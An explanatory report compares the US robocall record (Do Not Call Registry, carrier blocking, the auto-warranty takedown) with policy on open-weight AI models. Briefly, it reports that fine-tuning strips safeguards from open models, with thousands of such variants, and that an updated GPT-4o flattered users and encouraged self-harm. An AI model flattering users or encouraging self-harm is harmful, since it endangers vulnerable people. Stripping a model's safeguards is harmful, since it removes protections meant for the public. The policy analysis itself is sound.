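# Rules That Bind Only Compliant Actors: The US Robocall Record and Open-Weight AI Models

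## How a robocall and an open-weight model reach people

A legal duty works by changing the conduct of people who obey it. When most of a harm comes from people who ignore the law, a new duty burdens those who cause little of the harm and leaves most of it in place. This argument appears in debates over unwanted phone calls in the United States, which Congress has regulated since 1991, and over AI models that anyone can download, for which most rules are new or still proposals.

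A *robocall* is a phone call, usually dialled by a machine, that plays a prerecorded or artificial voice. Many are legal, such as a school's notice of a snow closure. An *illegal robocall* is one that breaks US law, such as a recorded sales pitch to someone who never gave written consent or a fraudster's message in the name of the tax office. Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls, legal and illegal, in 2025, as counted by the call-blocking company YouMail, and the yearly total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

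The *developer* of an AI model is the organisation that trains it and decides whether to publish its weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run it on suitable hardware. Users can reach a *closed model* only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The *deployer* is whoever puts a model to use.

### One argument, two subjects

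Kevin Rupy, a telecoms lawyer who has worked against illegal calls since 2014, made this argument about phone calls to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on July 22. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026), he said that the main consent law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, mostly burdens legitimate callers, while scammers routinely disregard it. He urged Congress not to build on "a compliance statute that bad actors will simply ignore". The bill he had in mind, the QUIET Act, would make callers disclose when a robocall uses AI to imitate a person (Congressional Research Service, *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*, 2026), but a caller who is already pretending to be someone's bank has no reason to do so.

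Rupy's factual claim has support from the people who trace calls. Joshua Bercu runs the Industry Traceback Group, the phone industry's body for finding the source of suspicious calls. Bercu (2025), in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, told Congress that most of the callers his group identifies are criminals or other malicious actors who "care little for compliance". (The group picks out calls that already look unlawful, so its sample leans towards criminals from the start.)

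Five days after Rupy spoke, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the same argument about downloaded models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), his comments were prompted by the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In a post that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that such a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the free ones, and Amodei conceded that a ban would shield US AI companies from competition, so on this point his argument went against the company's commercial interest.

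Licences have the same weakness. An article in Tech Policy Press calls licence terms meaningless against states, militaries and scammers who already operate outside the law. Some people extend the argument to developers. According to a Tech Policy Press piece favouring government review of open models, they hold that safety controls on such models are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes, and bad actors will run the altered versions. This is a much stronger claim than Amodei's, and it fits poorly with his call for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

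Rupy also thinks law can be useful. Much of his testimony describes enforcement that worked, and he wants more of it against fraudsters and the companies that let their calls through. Both men object to a duty at one point in a chain and ask for one at another. Whether they are right depends on what each chain looks like.

### From a caller to a phone

Suppose a caller abroad wants to reach a million Americans with a recorded message that claims to be from their bank. The equipment is cheap. The State of Michigan's *Anatomy of a Robocall*, a diagram for consumers, shows an autodialer, a recording and a list of numbers that the caller buys, guesses or copies from public sources. The caller does not check that list against the National Do Not Call Registry (the *Registry*), the federal list of numbers that telemarketers may not call. *Spoofing*, or showing a false number on the recipient's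 caller ID, makes the call appear to come from the bank.

The caller still needs a phone company. Any company that carries calls is a *voice provider*, or *carrier*, and the one that serves the caller is the *originating provider*. According to the *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, a disproportionate number of unlawful calls start with providers of *VoIP* (Voice over Internet Protocol), which is phone service over the internet. Fifty years ago a long-distance call within the country cost 25 to 50 cents a minute. Wholesale rates to US mobile phones are now under one cent a minute, and many providers bill in six-second steps instead of rounding up to the minute. At a cent a minute, a million six-second calls cost $1,000.

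The originating provider is in the best position to stop the campaign because the caller is its customer. It can refuse the account or close it after the first complaints, but some providers are reluctant to do either. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), an advocacy group, points out that each company on the path earns a fraction of a cent for every answered call. A small VoIP firm that authorities catch can also reopen under a new name.

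*Intermediate providers* then pass the call along. The FCC calls the first US company to receive a call from abroad a *gateway provider*. Any of these companies can refuse traffic from the company before it, but each one knows only which company passed it the call, not who placed it. Finally, the *terminating provider*, the recipient's own phone company, delivers the call, blocks it, or labels it as likely spam. Investigators trace the call back by asking each provider in turn who handed it the call.

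The robocalls that the Industry Traceback Group (2025) traced in 2024 made 4.9 hops on average, down from 5.9 the year before, so several companies usually have a chance to drop an illegal call. The caller was warned or lost service in 69% of the completed traces in 2024, compared with 84% in 2023. Rupy told Congress that a fraudster rejected by one provider looks for another route, so losing service slows fraudsters more than it stops them.

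A *chokepoint* is a step that many actors must pass through and that a few identifiable organisations control. Phone carriers fit the first part of this definition because every call must pass through one, but they fit the second part less well. The Industry Traceback Group's 2024 traces involved 714 providers, 275 of them new to the group.

It is unclear how many illegal callers are beyond the reach of US law. The Congressional Research Service cites research indicating that a significant proportion of illegal robocalls, perhaps the majority, start overseas. Rupy cites Industry Traceback Group figures from early 2026 in which fewer than 10% of traces involved calls from abroad. The group notes that some providers claim to be based in the US but appear to be elsewhere, so the lower figure probably understates the share of calls from abroad.

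Four federal measures matter most on this path:

- The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) bans robocalls to homes and mobile phones without the recipient's consent, with some exceptions.
- The Registry (2003) lets people put their numbers off limits to telemarketers.
- The Truth in Caller ID Act (2009, though the president signed it in December 2010) bans spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm.
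- The TRACED Act (2019) raised penalties for illegal robocalls and led to duties on carriers to authenticate caller ID and help trace calls.

Until 2019, then, Congress placed the duties chiefly on callers. The TRACED Act moved much of the weight onto carriers.

### From a developer to a private computer

An open-weight model starts with its developer, who has more power to prevent misuse before release than anyone has afterwards. The developer can test the finished model and keep the weights private if the results are bad. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself, so the warning does not stem from hostility to openness.

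The developer uploads the weights to a hosting site. The main one is Hugging Face, which has more than 200,000 text-generation models according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The site can refuse a model or take it down, which makes the model harder to find but does not affect copies that people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

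After downloading an open-weight model, a user can run it on their own hardware or on rented machines. Serving and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. A cloud company could in principle refuse to rent machines to a user, but someone with a smaller model and a good enough computer can run it without a cloud company.

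Users can also change the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The point about incentive seems sound, but the point about skill is weaker because one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

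*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself: monitor and rate-limit usage, spot anomalies, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

A robocaller needs a carrier for every call, so carriers can let the first hundred thousand calls through, learn from the complaints and block the rest. Someone who uses an open-weight model needs the hosting site only once, to download it. After that, they can run the model on private hardware as often as they like, and no company like the originating provider can close their account. Harmful uses may still depend on other companies. A fraudster who has a model write a scam script still has to reach a victim and collect the money, and phone companies and banks handle those steps.

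### How much harm a duty can remove

Three more terms make the argument precise. A *compliant actor* obeys a rule because it is the rule, and nobody has to catch them first. The *compliant share* is the part of a given harm that comes from compliant actors. *Substitution* is harm that returns by another route, or through another actor, after a measure closes one route. The fraction of the original harm that a measure removes, R, is then:

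R = s·c + (1 − s)·d − r

In these four cases, s is the compliant share, c is the fraction by which compliant actors cut the harm they cause, d is the fraction by which the measure reduces the harm everyone else causes, and r is substitution as a fraction of the original total. The inputs are invented.

| Case | s | c | d | r | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant actors cause most of the harm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
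| They cause little of it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| As above, plus a control that works on everyone else | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.81 |
| As above, and half the original harm comes back | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

When d is zero, R can never exceed s, no matter how carefully compliant actors follow the rules. This is Rupy and Amodei's argument in algebraic form. Raising d requires a control that works even on people who ignore the law, such as a carrier blocking a call. In the third case, such a control accounts for 0.72 of the 0.81.

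The compliant share also changes over time, partly because duties succeed. In the first case, compliant actors go from causing 0.90 of the original harm to 0.09, while everyone else still causes 0.10, so s falls from 0.9 to about 0.47. If calls then become so cheap that the others place ten times as many, total harm rises to 1.09, higher than before the duty existed, and s falls to about 0.08. Every compliant actor is still obeying the duty, and without it the total would be 1.90, but anyone looking only at the total would conclude that the duty had failed. Complaint figures have the same limitation. According to Bercu, robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, rose from about 1.7 million in 2014 to 4.5 million in 2017, while the 1991 law and the Registry were both in force. The rise alone doesn't show whether people stopped obeying the rules or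 whether there was more calling by people who had never obeyed them.

The formula leaves out cost. Rupy also objects that the consent law exposes businesses to expensive lawsuits, which is separate from the objection that it fails to stop scammers. Whether a duty with an R of 0.09 is worth having may depend on how much it costs to obey.

Substitution is the hardest term to estimate. Bercu told Congress that scam robocalls in 2025 were about 50% below their March 2021 peak, but that fraud losses had risen by 25% to 30% in the previous year as criminals turned to live calls aimed at chosen victims. His group traced 1,408 such calls in 2024, up from 607. Some of this is surely substitution, but it is hard to say how much, because the losses include scams that begin outside the phone network and the number of traces depends partly on what the group decides to trace.

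For open-weight models, the share of harm that comes from people whom a duty on deployers would reach is largely guesswork. Phone companies and regulators can at least sample calls and trace them to a caller, but developers who publish a model's weights can no longer see who is using it or for what.

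## The Do Not Call Registry: early success, later failure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps the Registry, which works only when telemarketers check it and don't call the listed numbers, because it cannot block calls itself. It seems to have worked very well for its first two years. Its reputation is much worse today, partly because illegal callers ignore it and partly because people judge it by counts of calls it could never have stopped.

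### How the list works

People can register a number online or by calling a toll-free line from that phone. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress*, which covers the two fiscal years through September 2025, people registered more than 10 million numbers in the four days after the launch on June 27, 2003. By September 2025 the registry held 258.5 million. Registrations do not expire. The FTC had planned to remove each number after five years, but Congress blocked this in 2008, before the first registrations expired.

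Telemarketers must remove newly listed numbers from their calling lists at least every 31 days, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). They can look up five area codes for free. Each further area code has cost $85 a year since October 1, 2026, up to $23,425 for the whole country, according to Rijo's *Telemarketers face $85 per area code as FTC raises Do Not Call* (2026). In fiscal 2025, 1,834 organisations paid a total of $17.7 million for access, and another 7,182 used only the free area codes.

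Charities, political campaigns and pollsters may still call listed numbers. A company may also call a person who bought from it in the past 18 months or asked about a product in the past three months, unless that person has told it to stop. Written permission also makes a call legal.

A company that calls listed numbers without a legal excuse risks a civil penalty. Since 2003 the FTC has filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted sales calls, against 570 companies and 449 individuals. It has collected nearly $400 million, though the people behind illegal robocalls rarely pay their fines. The FCC and the states can also bring cases, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 consent law, lets recipients sue.

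Most illegal robocalls would be illegal even if the Registry had never existed. The 1991 law and its regulations already ban recorded sales calls to anyone who has not agreed to them in writing, whether or not their number is on the list. The Congressional Research Service explains that listing a number extends the ban to live salespeople.

### The first two years

In February 2004 the FTC published a Harris Interactive poll in which 57% of US adults said they had signed up for the registry. Among those who had, 92% reported fewer telemarketing calls and 25% reported none. A later survey by Customer Care Alliance, which the FTC also publicised, found that people on the list were getting an average of 6 telemarketing calls a month, compared with 22 for people not on it. Those on the list estimated that about 80% of the calls they used to get had stopped.

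The reported 80% cut in calls exactly matched the FTC's target, but Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found the result questionable. GAO's *Telemarketing* (2005) explains that nobody had counted calls before the Registry opened, so the FTC had no baseline. The 80% figure relied on people's memories of how many calls they had received at least three months earlier. One of the two surveys also lacked a probability sample, so its results may not hold for the whole country.

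The comparison of 6 calls with 22 is more reliable because it does not depend on people's memory of how many calls they got before the list. But people chose whether to sign up, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the survey figures suggest that they did. If 6 calls were a fifth of what listed people used to get, they used to get about 30, well above the 22 that unlisted people were getting. Perhaps the people who got the most calls signed up first, in which case the gap between 6 and 22 understates how much the Registry reduced their calls. Or perhaps they overestimated how many calls they used to get, and 80% is too high. The cut is 73% on one baseline and 80% on the other, a small difference for surveys this crude.

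Complaint counts, which don't depend on a survey, also suggest that the registry worked at first. By the end of 2003 people had listed over 55 million numbers and filed 150,409 complaints, fewer than three for every thousand numbers. Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, credited the industry with "exceptional compliance".

If callers who ignored the law carried on as before, the 73% to 80% cut means that compliant callers had been making at least roughly that share of telemarketing calls to listed people. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the surveys, but even if the true cut was 60%, most of the nuisance calls in 2003 came from callers who would stop when the law required it.

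### Why the callers obeyed

The complaints from 2003 contained just over 55,000 company names, some of them no doubt misspellings of others. Fewer than 45 of those names drew more than 100 complaints, few enough for an agency to deal with the companies one at a time.

Companies like these had good reasons to stay on the right side of the FTC. A firm that sells mortgages has to give its name to close the sale, and it has an address and assets, so a court can make it pay. Obeying was fairly cheap, too. Each live call took up a salesperson's time, which the firm could spend on people who had not asked it to leave them alone. (Telemarketers did fight the rule in court, so they presumably expected to lose some sales.)

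Some well-known firms still broke the rules, usually in cases near the limits of the exemptions. Columbia House, a mail-order music club, settled with the government in 2005 after the FTC found that its telemarketers were calling former customers past the 18-month limit. Ameriquest Mortgage agreed to a penalty for calling people on the registry whose names it had bought from a lead generator, a company that collects and sells potential customers' details. Craftmatic, which sold adjustable beds, had treated sweepstakes entry forms as the start of a business relationship.

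These firms were not strictly compliant, since someone had to catch them. But the FTC could find them, unlike fraudsters who hide behind false numbers, and they paid. A rule with some enforcement behind it can therefore restrain more callers than the ones who obey out of principle.

Companies keep trying to exploit the exemptions. In 2023 the government sued Fluent and Viceroy Media over what the FTC calls consent farms, websites that offer free prizes or job leads and trick visitors into "agreeing" to sales calls from dozens or even hundreds of companies. The FTC says a lead generator cannot collect consent to robocalls and pass it on, because the caller has to get it directly. A telemarketer who buys such leads may appear compliant while making thousands of illegal calls.

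### Complaints since 2009

The FTC's complaint figures are the longest record of what happened next. The agency's fiscal year runs from October to September. The monthly averages for 2021 to 2023, and all the averages for live callers, are the Data Book's annual totals divided by twelve.

| Period | Robocall complaints a month | Live-caller complaints a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2009 | 63,000 | no figure |
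| Fiscal 2017 | 375,000 | no figure |
| Fiscal 2021 | 286,000 | 92,000 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 154,000 | 74,000 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 96,000 | 61,000 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 92,000 | 64,000 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 133,000 | 67,000 |

The FTC blames technology for the sixfold rise to 2017. By its account, VoIP let callers "who refuse to comply with the Registry" call cheaply from anywhere in the world, automatic dialling let one person place huge numbers of calls, and spoofing hid the callers from investigators.

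This explanation is convincing because cheap calling removed the conditions that had made the Registry work. Callers no longer needed a real name, a US address or a room full of staff. The explanation also holds even if every telemarketer who obeyed in 2004 kept obeying. It remains an after-the-fact explanation, because the FTC has no figures that separate the effect of cheap calling from other possible causes, such as people growing more used to filing complaints.

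The FTC's explanation for the fall in complaints after 2017 is weaker. It partly credits the agency's own enforcement, which had moved on to VoIP providers and the makers of dialling software. That may well be right, but complaints also fall when people stop bothering to complain, or when a phone labels a call as spam and its owner doesn't answer. The FTC has helped with this labelling since August 2017 by publishing the reported numbers every day, which call-blocking companies use. The 46% rise in robocall complaints in fiscal 2025 is just as hard to interpret. In Utah, for example, complaints fell by about 66% between 2021 and 2024 and then rose by 36% in a year, and KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* notes that the data do not show why.

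The live-caller column is the better guide to the Registry itself, because the FTC checks that a number is on the list before it accepts a complaint about a live call, whereas a sales robocall is generally illegal whether or not the number is listed. In fiscal 2025 people filed 802,144 complaints about live callers, about three for every thousand listed numbers. That is close to the rate in 2003, when Muris was praising the industry, and the 2003 figure covers only part of a year.

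The comparison is rough because the list now includes disconnected numbers, which lower the rate, and people may have given up on complaining. Some of today's live callers are also fraudsters who would ignore any list. But these figures give no evidence that ordinary telemarketers went back to calling listed numbers.

### Three counts that people mix up

The Data Book cautions that complaints are unverified and are not a survey, but the FTC's own publicity has confused the number of complaints with the number of calls. Its press release for the 2025 figures announced that unwanted calls were about 48% lower than in fiscal 2021. The 48% drop was in complaints of all kinds, which fell from 5.0 million to 2.6 million. YouMail's count of robocalls hardly changed over roughly the same years.

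That count covers every robocall, lawful or not. It was 58.5 billion in 2019, before the TRACED Act took effect, 52.8 billion in 2024, and slightly lower in 2025. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the twelve months to June 2026 at 48.7 billion, the lowest twelve-month total since November 2022. The news site ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported the July count. In the monthly series below, the November volume and the changes for November and April are calculated from YouMail's other figures.

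| Month | All robocalls (billions) | Change on a year earlier | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 3.8 | −24% | YouMail |
| November 2025 | about 3.9 | about −18% | YouMail, Telecompetitor |
| December 2025 | 4.1 | −5.7% | Telecompetitor |
| January 2026 | 3.9 | −18% | ConsumerAffairs |
| February 2026 | 3.8 | −14% | YouMail |
| March 2026 | 4.2 | −12.5% | YouMail |
| April 2026 | 4.2 | about −16% | Congressional Research Service |
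| May 2026 | 4.1 | −14.9% | YouMail |
| June 2026 | 4.25 | −4.6% | YouMail |
| July 2026 | 4.35 | little change | ConsumerAffairs |

The large year-over-year falls early in 2026 are partly due to the comparison with early 2025, because robocalls peaked that April at about 5 billion. By July the gap had closed. This may be why WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), from late October, has a headline about robocalls holding steady but a first sentence about unwanted calls declining. Both descriptions of the year are defensible.

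YouMail also sorts robocalls by type, and the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, uses only the scam and sales calls in its analysis. PIRG's *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) reports that these averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025, a six-year high and slightly above the 2019 average. They made up about 57% of all robocalls in 2025 and totaled 29.6 billion for the full year, or about 2.5 billion a month. In July 2026 YouMail counted 2.13 billion telemarketing and suspected scam calls, 49% of all robocalls. If that month is typical, the volume has returned to its 2024 level.

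YouMail's total counts all robocalls and is about twice PIRG's series, which counts only scam and sales calls, so mixing the two can show changes that never happened. A table on the website ScamVerify shows "unwanted calls" falling 44%, from 50.5 billion in 2021 to 28.1 billion in 2022, which the site attributes to caller ID authentication. The drop appears because the table counts all robocalls up to 2021 and only scam and sales calls after that. YouMail's total held fairly steady over the same period.

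AARP, the organisation for older Americans, makes the opposite mistake and describes the whole total, 58.5 billion in 2019 and 52.5 billion in 2025, as scam calls. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes for Stronger Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) calls PIRG's 29.6 billion scam and sales calls "scam robocalls and texts". The problem also appears in an academic paper, *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026), which gives 2.56 billion as the monthly average for all US robocalls in 2025 and, in the same paragraph, 4.1 billion for December alone. A reader could easily conclude that robocalls rose by 60% at the end of the year.

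In May 2025 YouMail counted about 690 million scam calls, or 14% of all robocalls, according to ConsumerAffairs' *The number of annoying robocalls dipped slightly in May*. Scam and sales calls together came to 2.7 billion that month, so about three quarters of PIRG's category was telemarketing.

### Have the restrictions reduced illegal robocalls?

No published series counts illegal robocalls, so none can directly test the common claim that restrictions have barely reduced them. Whether a recorded sales pitch is legal depends on whether the person who answers once gave written consent, which nobody can tell from the recording. PIRG's category therefore includes some lawful sales calls. It also leaves out other unlawful calls, such as automated reminders to mobile phones whose owners never agreed to them.

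One way around the problem is a honeypot, a set of phone numbers that exist only to record whoever calls them. Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip ran one with more than 100,000 numbers, gathered findings from 65 countries and logged 8.7 million calls over nine months. Nobody had requested sales calls to these numbers, except perhaps a previous holder. The team found that the United States had a far worse robocall problem than the other countries, which suggests that the YouMail and FTC figures reflect more than Americans' readiness to complain. But nine months is too short to show a trend.

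The evidence up to 2017 supports the claim fairly well, because better reporting is unlikely to explain all of the sixfold rise in complaints. Nobody can know how many more calls there would have been without the rules.

The trend since 2021 depends on which calls are counted. Total robocalls have hardly changed, but the total includes many lawful calls. Scam and sales robocalls combined were higher in 2025 than in 2019 and have since fallen back. Scam robocalls alone seem to have dropped a lot. Bercu, whose group has an interest in good news, estimates that they have halved since 2021. YouMail's data also suggest a large drop. Scams were 42% of Alabama's robocalls in 2021, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Scam Robocalls*, and 14% of robocalls nationally in May 2025. Alabama may not be representative, and YouMail may have changed how it sorts calls, but a difference that large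 is unlikely to be pure noise.

So "barely reduced" is about right for scam and sales robocalls combined, but probably wrong for scam robocalls alone. Although scam calls have fallen, the average loss per victim has not. It was $3,690 in the first half of 2025, according to PIRG, and $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR.

The Registry contributed little to the drop in scam robocalls. Between 2021 and 2025 the list grew by about 6% and otherwise worked much as before, and fraudsters had always ignored it. The bigger change in those years was the increased pressure on the phone companies that carried their calls.

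## The auto warranty calls: banning the callers, then blocking their traffic

For several years the most familiar scam call in America was a recording about a car's extended warranty. Americans received an estimated 13 billion of these calls in 2021, according to the call-blocking company Robokiller's *Car warranty robocalls plummeted in late 2022* (2022). One network placed billions of them. Courts banned the two men at its centre from telemarketing, but the calls continued. The FCC then turned to the phone companies that carried the traffic, and within months the calls had nearly disappeared. People who want more enforcement often cite the case, but some get the dates wrong, and the dates affect which measure deserves the credit.

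### Two bans and five billion calls

This history comes from the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023), which fined the network's companies. Roy Cox agreed to a permanent telemarketing ban in 2013, ending a federal robocall case against him. Aaron Jones accepted a Texas order in 2011 to obey the telemarketing laws. A federal court in California imposed a ban similar to Cox's on Jones in 2017, after he failed to contest an FTC lawsuit, and a court in Florida banned him again in 2019. According to the FCC, the two men were running a robocall operation through companies in the United States, Panama and Hungary by July 2018 at the latest.

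The network earned commissions by finding leads for firms that sell vehicle service contracts, which cover the cost of future repairs. The recording claimed to be a final courtesy call about "your car's extended warranty". Anyone who pressed 1 reached an operator, who asked about the car and passed the call to a sales agent. The FCC found the messages false in almost every respect. The callers could not extend anyone's existing warranty, and pressing 2 to get off the list did nothing.

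From January to March 2021 the network placed 5.19 billion calls to 550 million phone numbers, an average of about 58 million calls a day and more than nine per number. Internet phone lines let it run more than 15,000 calls at once. It displayed over a million different caller IDs, chosen to match the area code of the person it was calling, so people could not stop the calls by blocking one number at a time. Two of its carriers, Avid Telecom and Great Choice Telecom, advertised a supply of fresh numbers, and Great Choice's system changed the caller ID after every call.

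In a random sample of 33,333 calls, the FCC found that 11,982 (36%) went to numbers on the Registry. The Registry held roughly 244 million numbers in 2021, equal to 44% of the total the network called, and some of those were disconnected. So 36% is about what one would expect from a caller who never checked the list.

### July 2022 by date

At the start of July 2022, Ohio had just settled with G4 Telecom, one of the network's carriers. G4 agreed to pay $20,000, stop carrying illegal robocalls and screen its future customers.

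On July 7 the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to eight small carriers. Each had to stop the traffic, report within 48 hours what it had done, and explain within 14 days how it would keep such callers off its network. The same day, the agency's *Robocall Enforcement Notice to All U.S.-Based Voice Service Providers* (2022) permitted but did not require every US carrier to block traffic from those eight. This permission protected carriers from liability under communications law for refusing the calls. The FCC added that it would issue an order to all carriers if any of the eight failed to comply.

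Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued the callers that day. His suit named 22 defendants, led by Cox, Jones and Stacey Yim, whom the FCC identifies as Jones's wife. It accused them of placing as many as 77 million robocalls a day, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Yost Files Suit Alleging Massive Robocall Scheme* (2022).

At least four of the eight carriers belonged to the network itself, and the FCC later fined those four, Fugle Telecom, Geist Telecom, Mobi Telecom and Virtual Telecom, as parts of it. They had no reason to drop the bad customer, because the same people ran both businesses. None of the four answered the FCC's letter. But most carriers do respond. By January 2023 the FCC had warned more than twenty, and almost all either showed that they had cut off the traffic or said they were closing down, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FCC Warns More Providers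 to Cease and Desist Their Support for Robocallers* (2023).

On July 21, the day the 14 days ran out, the FCC (2022) ordered all US carriers to take all necessary steps to avoid carrying the network's calls. *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2022) described this as the first time the agency had "flat-out directed all phone companies" to block a campaign. But instead of cutting off the network and the eight carriers, a carrier could investigate and send the FCC a written report by August 4, according to TransNexus' *What happens when providers don't stop robocalls* (2022). A carrier that did too little risked the FCC treating it as a knowing participant, so blocking was the easy choice.

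### How far the calls fell

Three call-protection companies, YouMail, Robokiller and Hiya, tracked the warranty calls in different ways. The FCC relied on YouMail and Robokiller in its fining decision. Hiya (2022) counted reports from its users.

| Company | What it counted | Earlier level | June 2022 | Later level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouMail | Calls a day getting through to consumers | nearly 30 million (before November 2021) | about 5 million | under 1 million (July 18, 2022) |
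| Robokiller | Calls a month | about 1.1 billion (2021 average) | nearly 1 billion | under 7 million (September 2022) |
| Hiya | User reports a day | over 25,000 (autumn 2021) | no figure | under 2,000 (mid-September 2022) |

All three found a drop of more than 90% from the earlier level. Complaints to the FTC about warranties and protection plans, a measure that does not come from a call-blocking company, also fell by more than 84% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, according to a later post by Robokiller.

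The companies disagree about nearly everything else, including the number of calls and when they collapsed. Robokiller reported a billion calls in June, or about 33 million a day, more than six times YouMail's figure for that month. By YouMail's data, the calls had almost stopped by July 18. By Robokiller's, they fell 43% in July and a further 40% in August, which still left well over 100 million calls in August and puts the collapse in September.

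Blocking inside the phone network may explain the difference. YouMail's data come almost entirely from calls that reach a customer's phone, so they leave out calls that carriers have already stopped. If Robokiller's estimates include some of those, both companies could be right, because the callers could have kept dialling while carriers let fewer and fewer of their calls through. This is a guess, and Robokiller describes its figures as calls that Americans received, which counts against it.

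### Which measure stopped them

Rupy told Congress in 2026 that the FCC's letters and order cut the calls by 80% "within a mere 24 hours of their issuance". The dates rule this out. In the fining decision he cites, the FCC gives the 80% fall as of July 20, 13 days after the letters and one day before the order, and does not mention 24 hours. The 24 hours may come from that one-day gap, with the sequence reversed.

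YouMail's figures raise a bigger problem for the usual account. The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?* quotes the company's analysis from that July, in which warranty calls had already dropped from nearly 30 million a day to about 5 million by June. So of a total fall of roughly 29 million calls a day, 25 million, or 86%, came before the letters, the lawsuit and the order. YouMail credited nine months of coordinated work by the industry and the authorities. The famous 80% is the fall from 5 million to under 1 million. (Robokiller's figures show no such earlier decline, so anyone who trusts them can give July's measures much more of the credit.)

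In July, though, calls from the Cox and Jones network were down to near zero, according to YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, whom Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction In Auto Warranty Scam* quotes. He said other people's warranty calls continued, probably at 500,000 to a million. This is useful evidence because a summer lull or better spam filters should have reduced both groups' calls, but only those from the network that the FCC and Ohio had named fell to near zero.

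It is much harder to say which of the July measures stopped the calls. Techdirt credits Ohio's lawsuit, and the FCC credits its own actions. *ITG 2022 Year in Review* (2023), published by USTelecom, the trade association that runs the Industry Traceback Group, credits enforcement based on traceback. The letters, the permission to block and the lawsuit all came on July 7, so daily call counts can't separate their effects. The lawsuit looks like a weak explanation on its own, since three earlier cases hadn't stopped Jones. But this one named 22 defendants at once, and Ohio had just forced one of their carriers to settle.

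YouMail had already seen the fall by July 18, so the July 21 order cannot have caused it unless carriers acted early because they knew the order was coming. They may well have, since the FCC had announced the order two weeks before.

The order more likely helped by keeping the calls from coming back. Fifteen months later, Michael Rudolph (2023), YouMail's chief technology officer, told a Senate subcommittee in *Protecting Americans from Robocalls* that warranty robocalls were 99% below their peak of 150 million a week, and that the few left appeared to be lawful. He called the July 21 order the final blow. By contrast, Jones had gone back to calling, or never stopped, after each court order against him. Any claim that pressure on carriers works better than bans on callers rests mainly on this difference, which holds whichever of July's measures took effect first.

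### Whether other robocalls took their place

The total number of robocalls is a poor test of whether new scams replaced the blocked calls, although substitution would show up there first. By YouMail's count, Americans received 144.3 million robocalls a day in June 2022, 123.1 million in July and 144.4 million in August. From these figures alone, one might conclude that the blocking worked for a month and that new scams then filled the whole gap.

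The warranty calls were too few to explain July's drop in robocalls. By YouMail's figures, July's measures removed about 4 million calls a day, less than 3% of June's total. Robocall volume had risen or fallen by an average of 7.4% a month over the previous year, according to TransNexus' *Robocalls down in July* (2022), so a 3% change would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. In *U.S. Phones Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in July* (2022), YouMail attributed the drop mainly to the July 4 holiday and two extra weekend days, when robocallers make fewer calls.

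August's rise was also too broad for substitution to fully explain. Telemarketing robocalls rose by 32% and scam calls by 8%, but payment reminders and notifications, which displaced warranty sellers were not sending, also rose by about 15%. YouMail's *U.S. Phones Received Just Under 4.5 Billion Robocalls in August* (2022) identifies a tax debt relief pitch as the month's most unwanted campaign, with tens of millions of calls a week. That was enough to replace the lost warranty calls, but the campaign was already running in July, and YouMail did not connect it with Cox and Jones.

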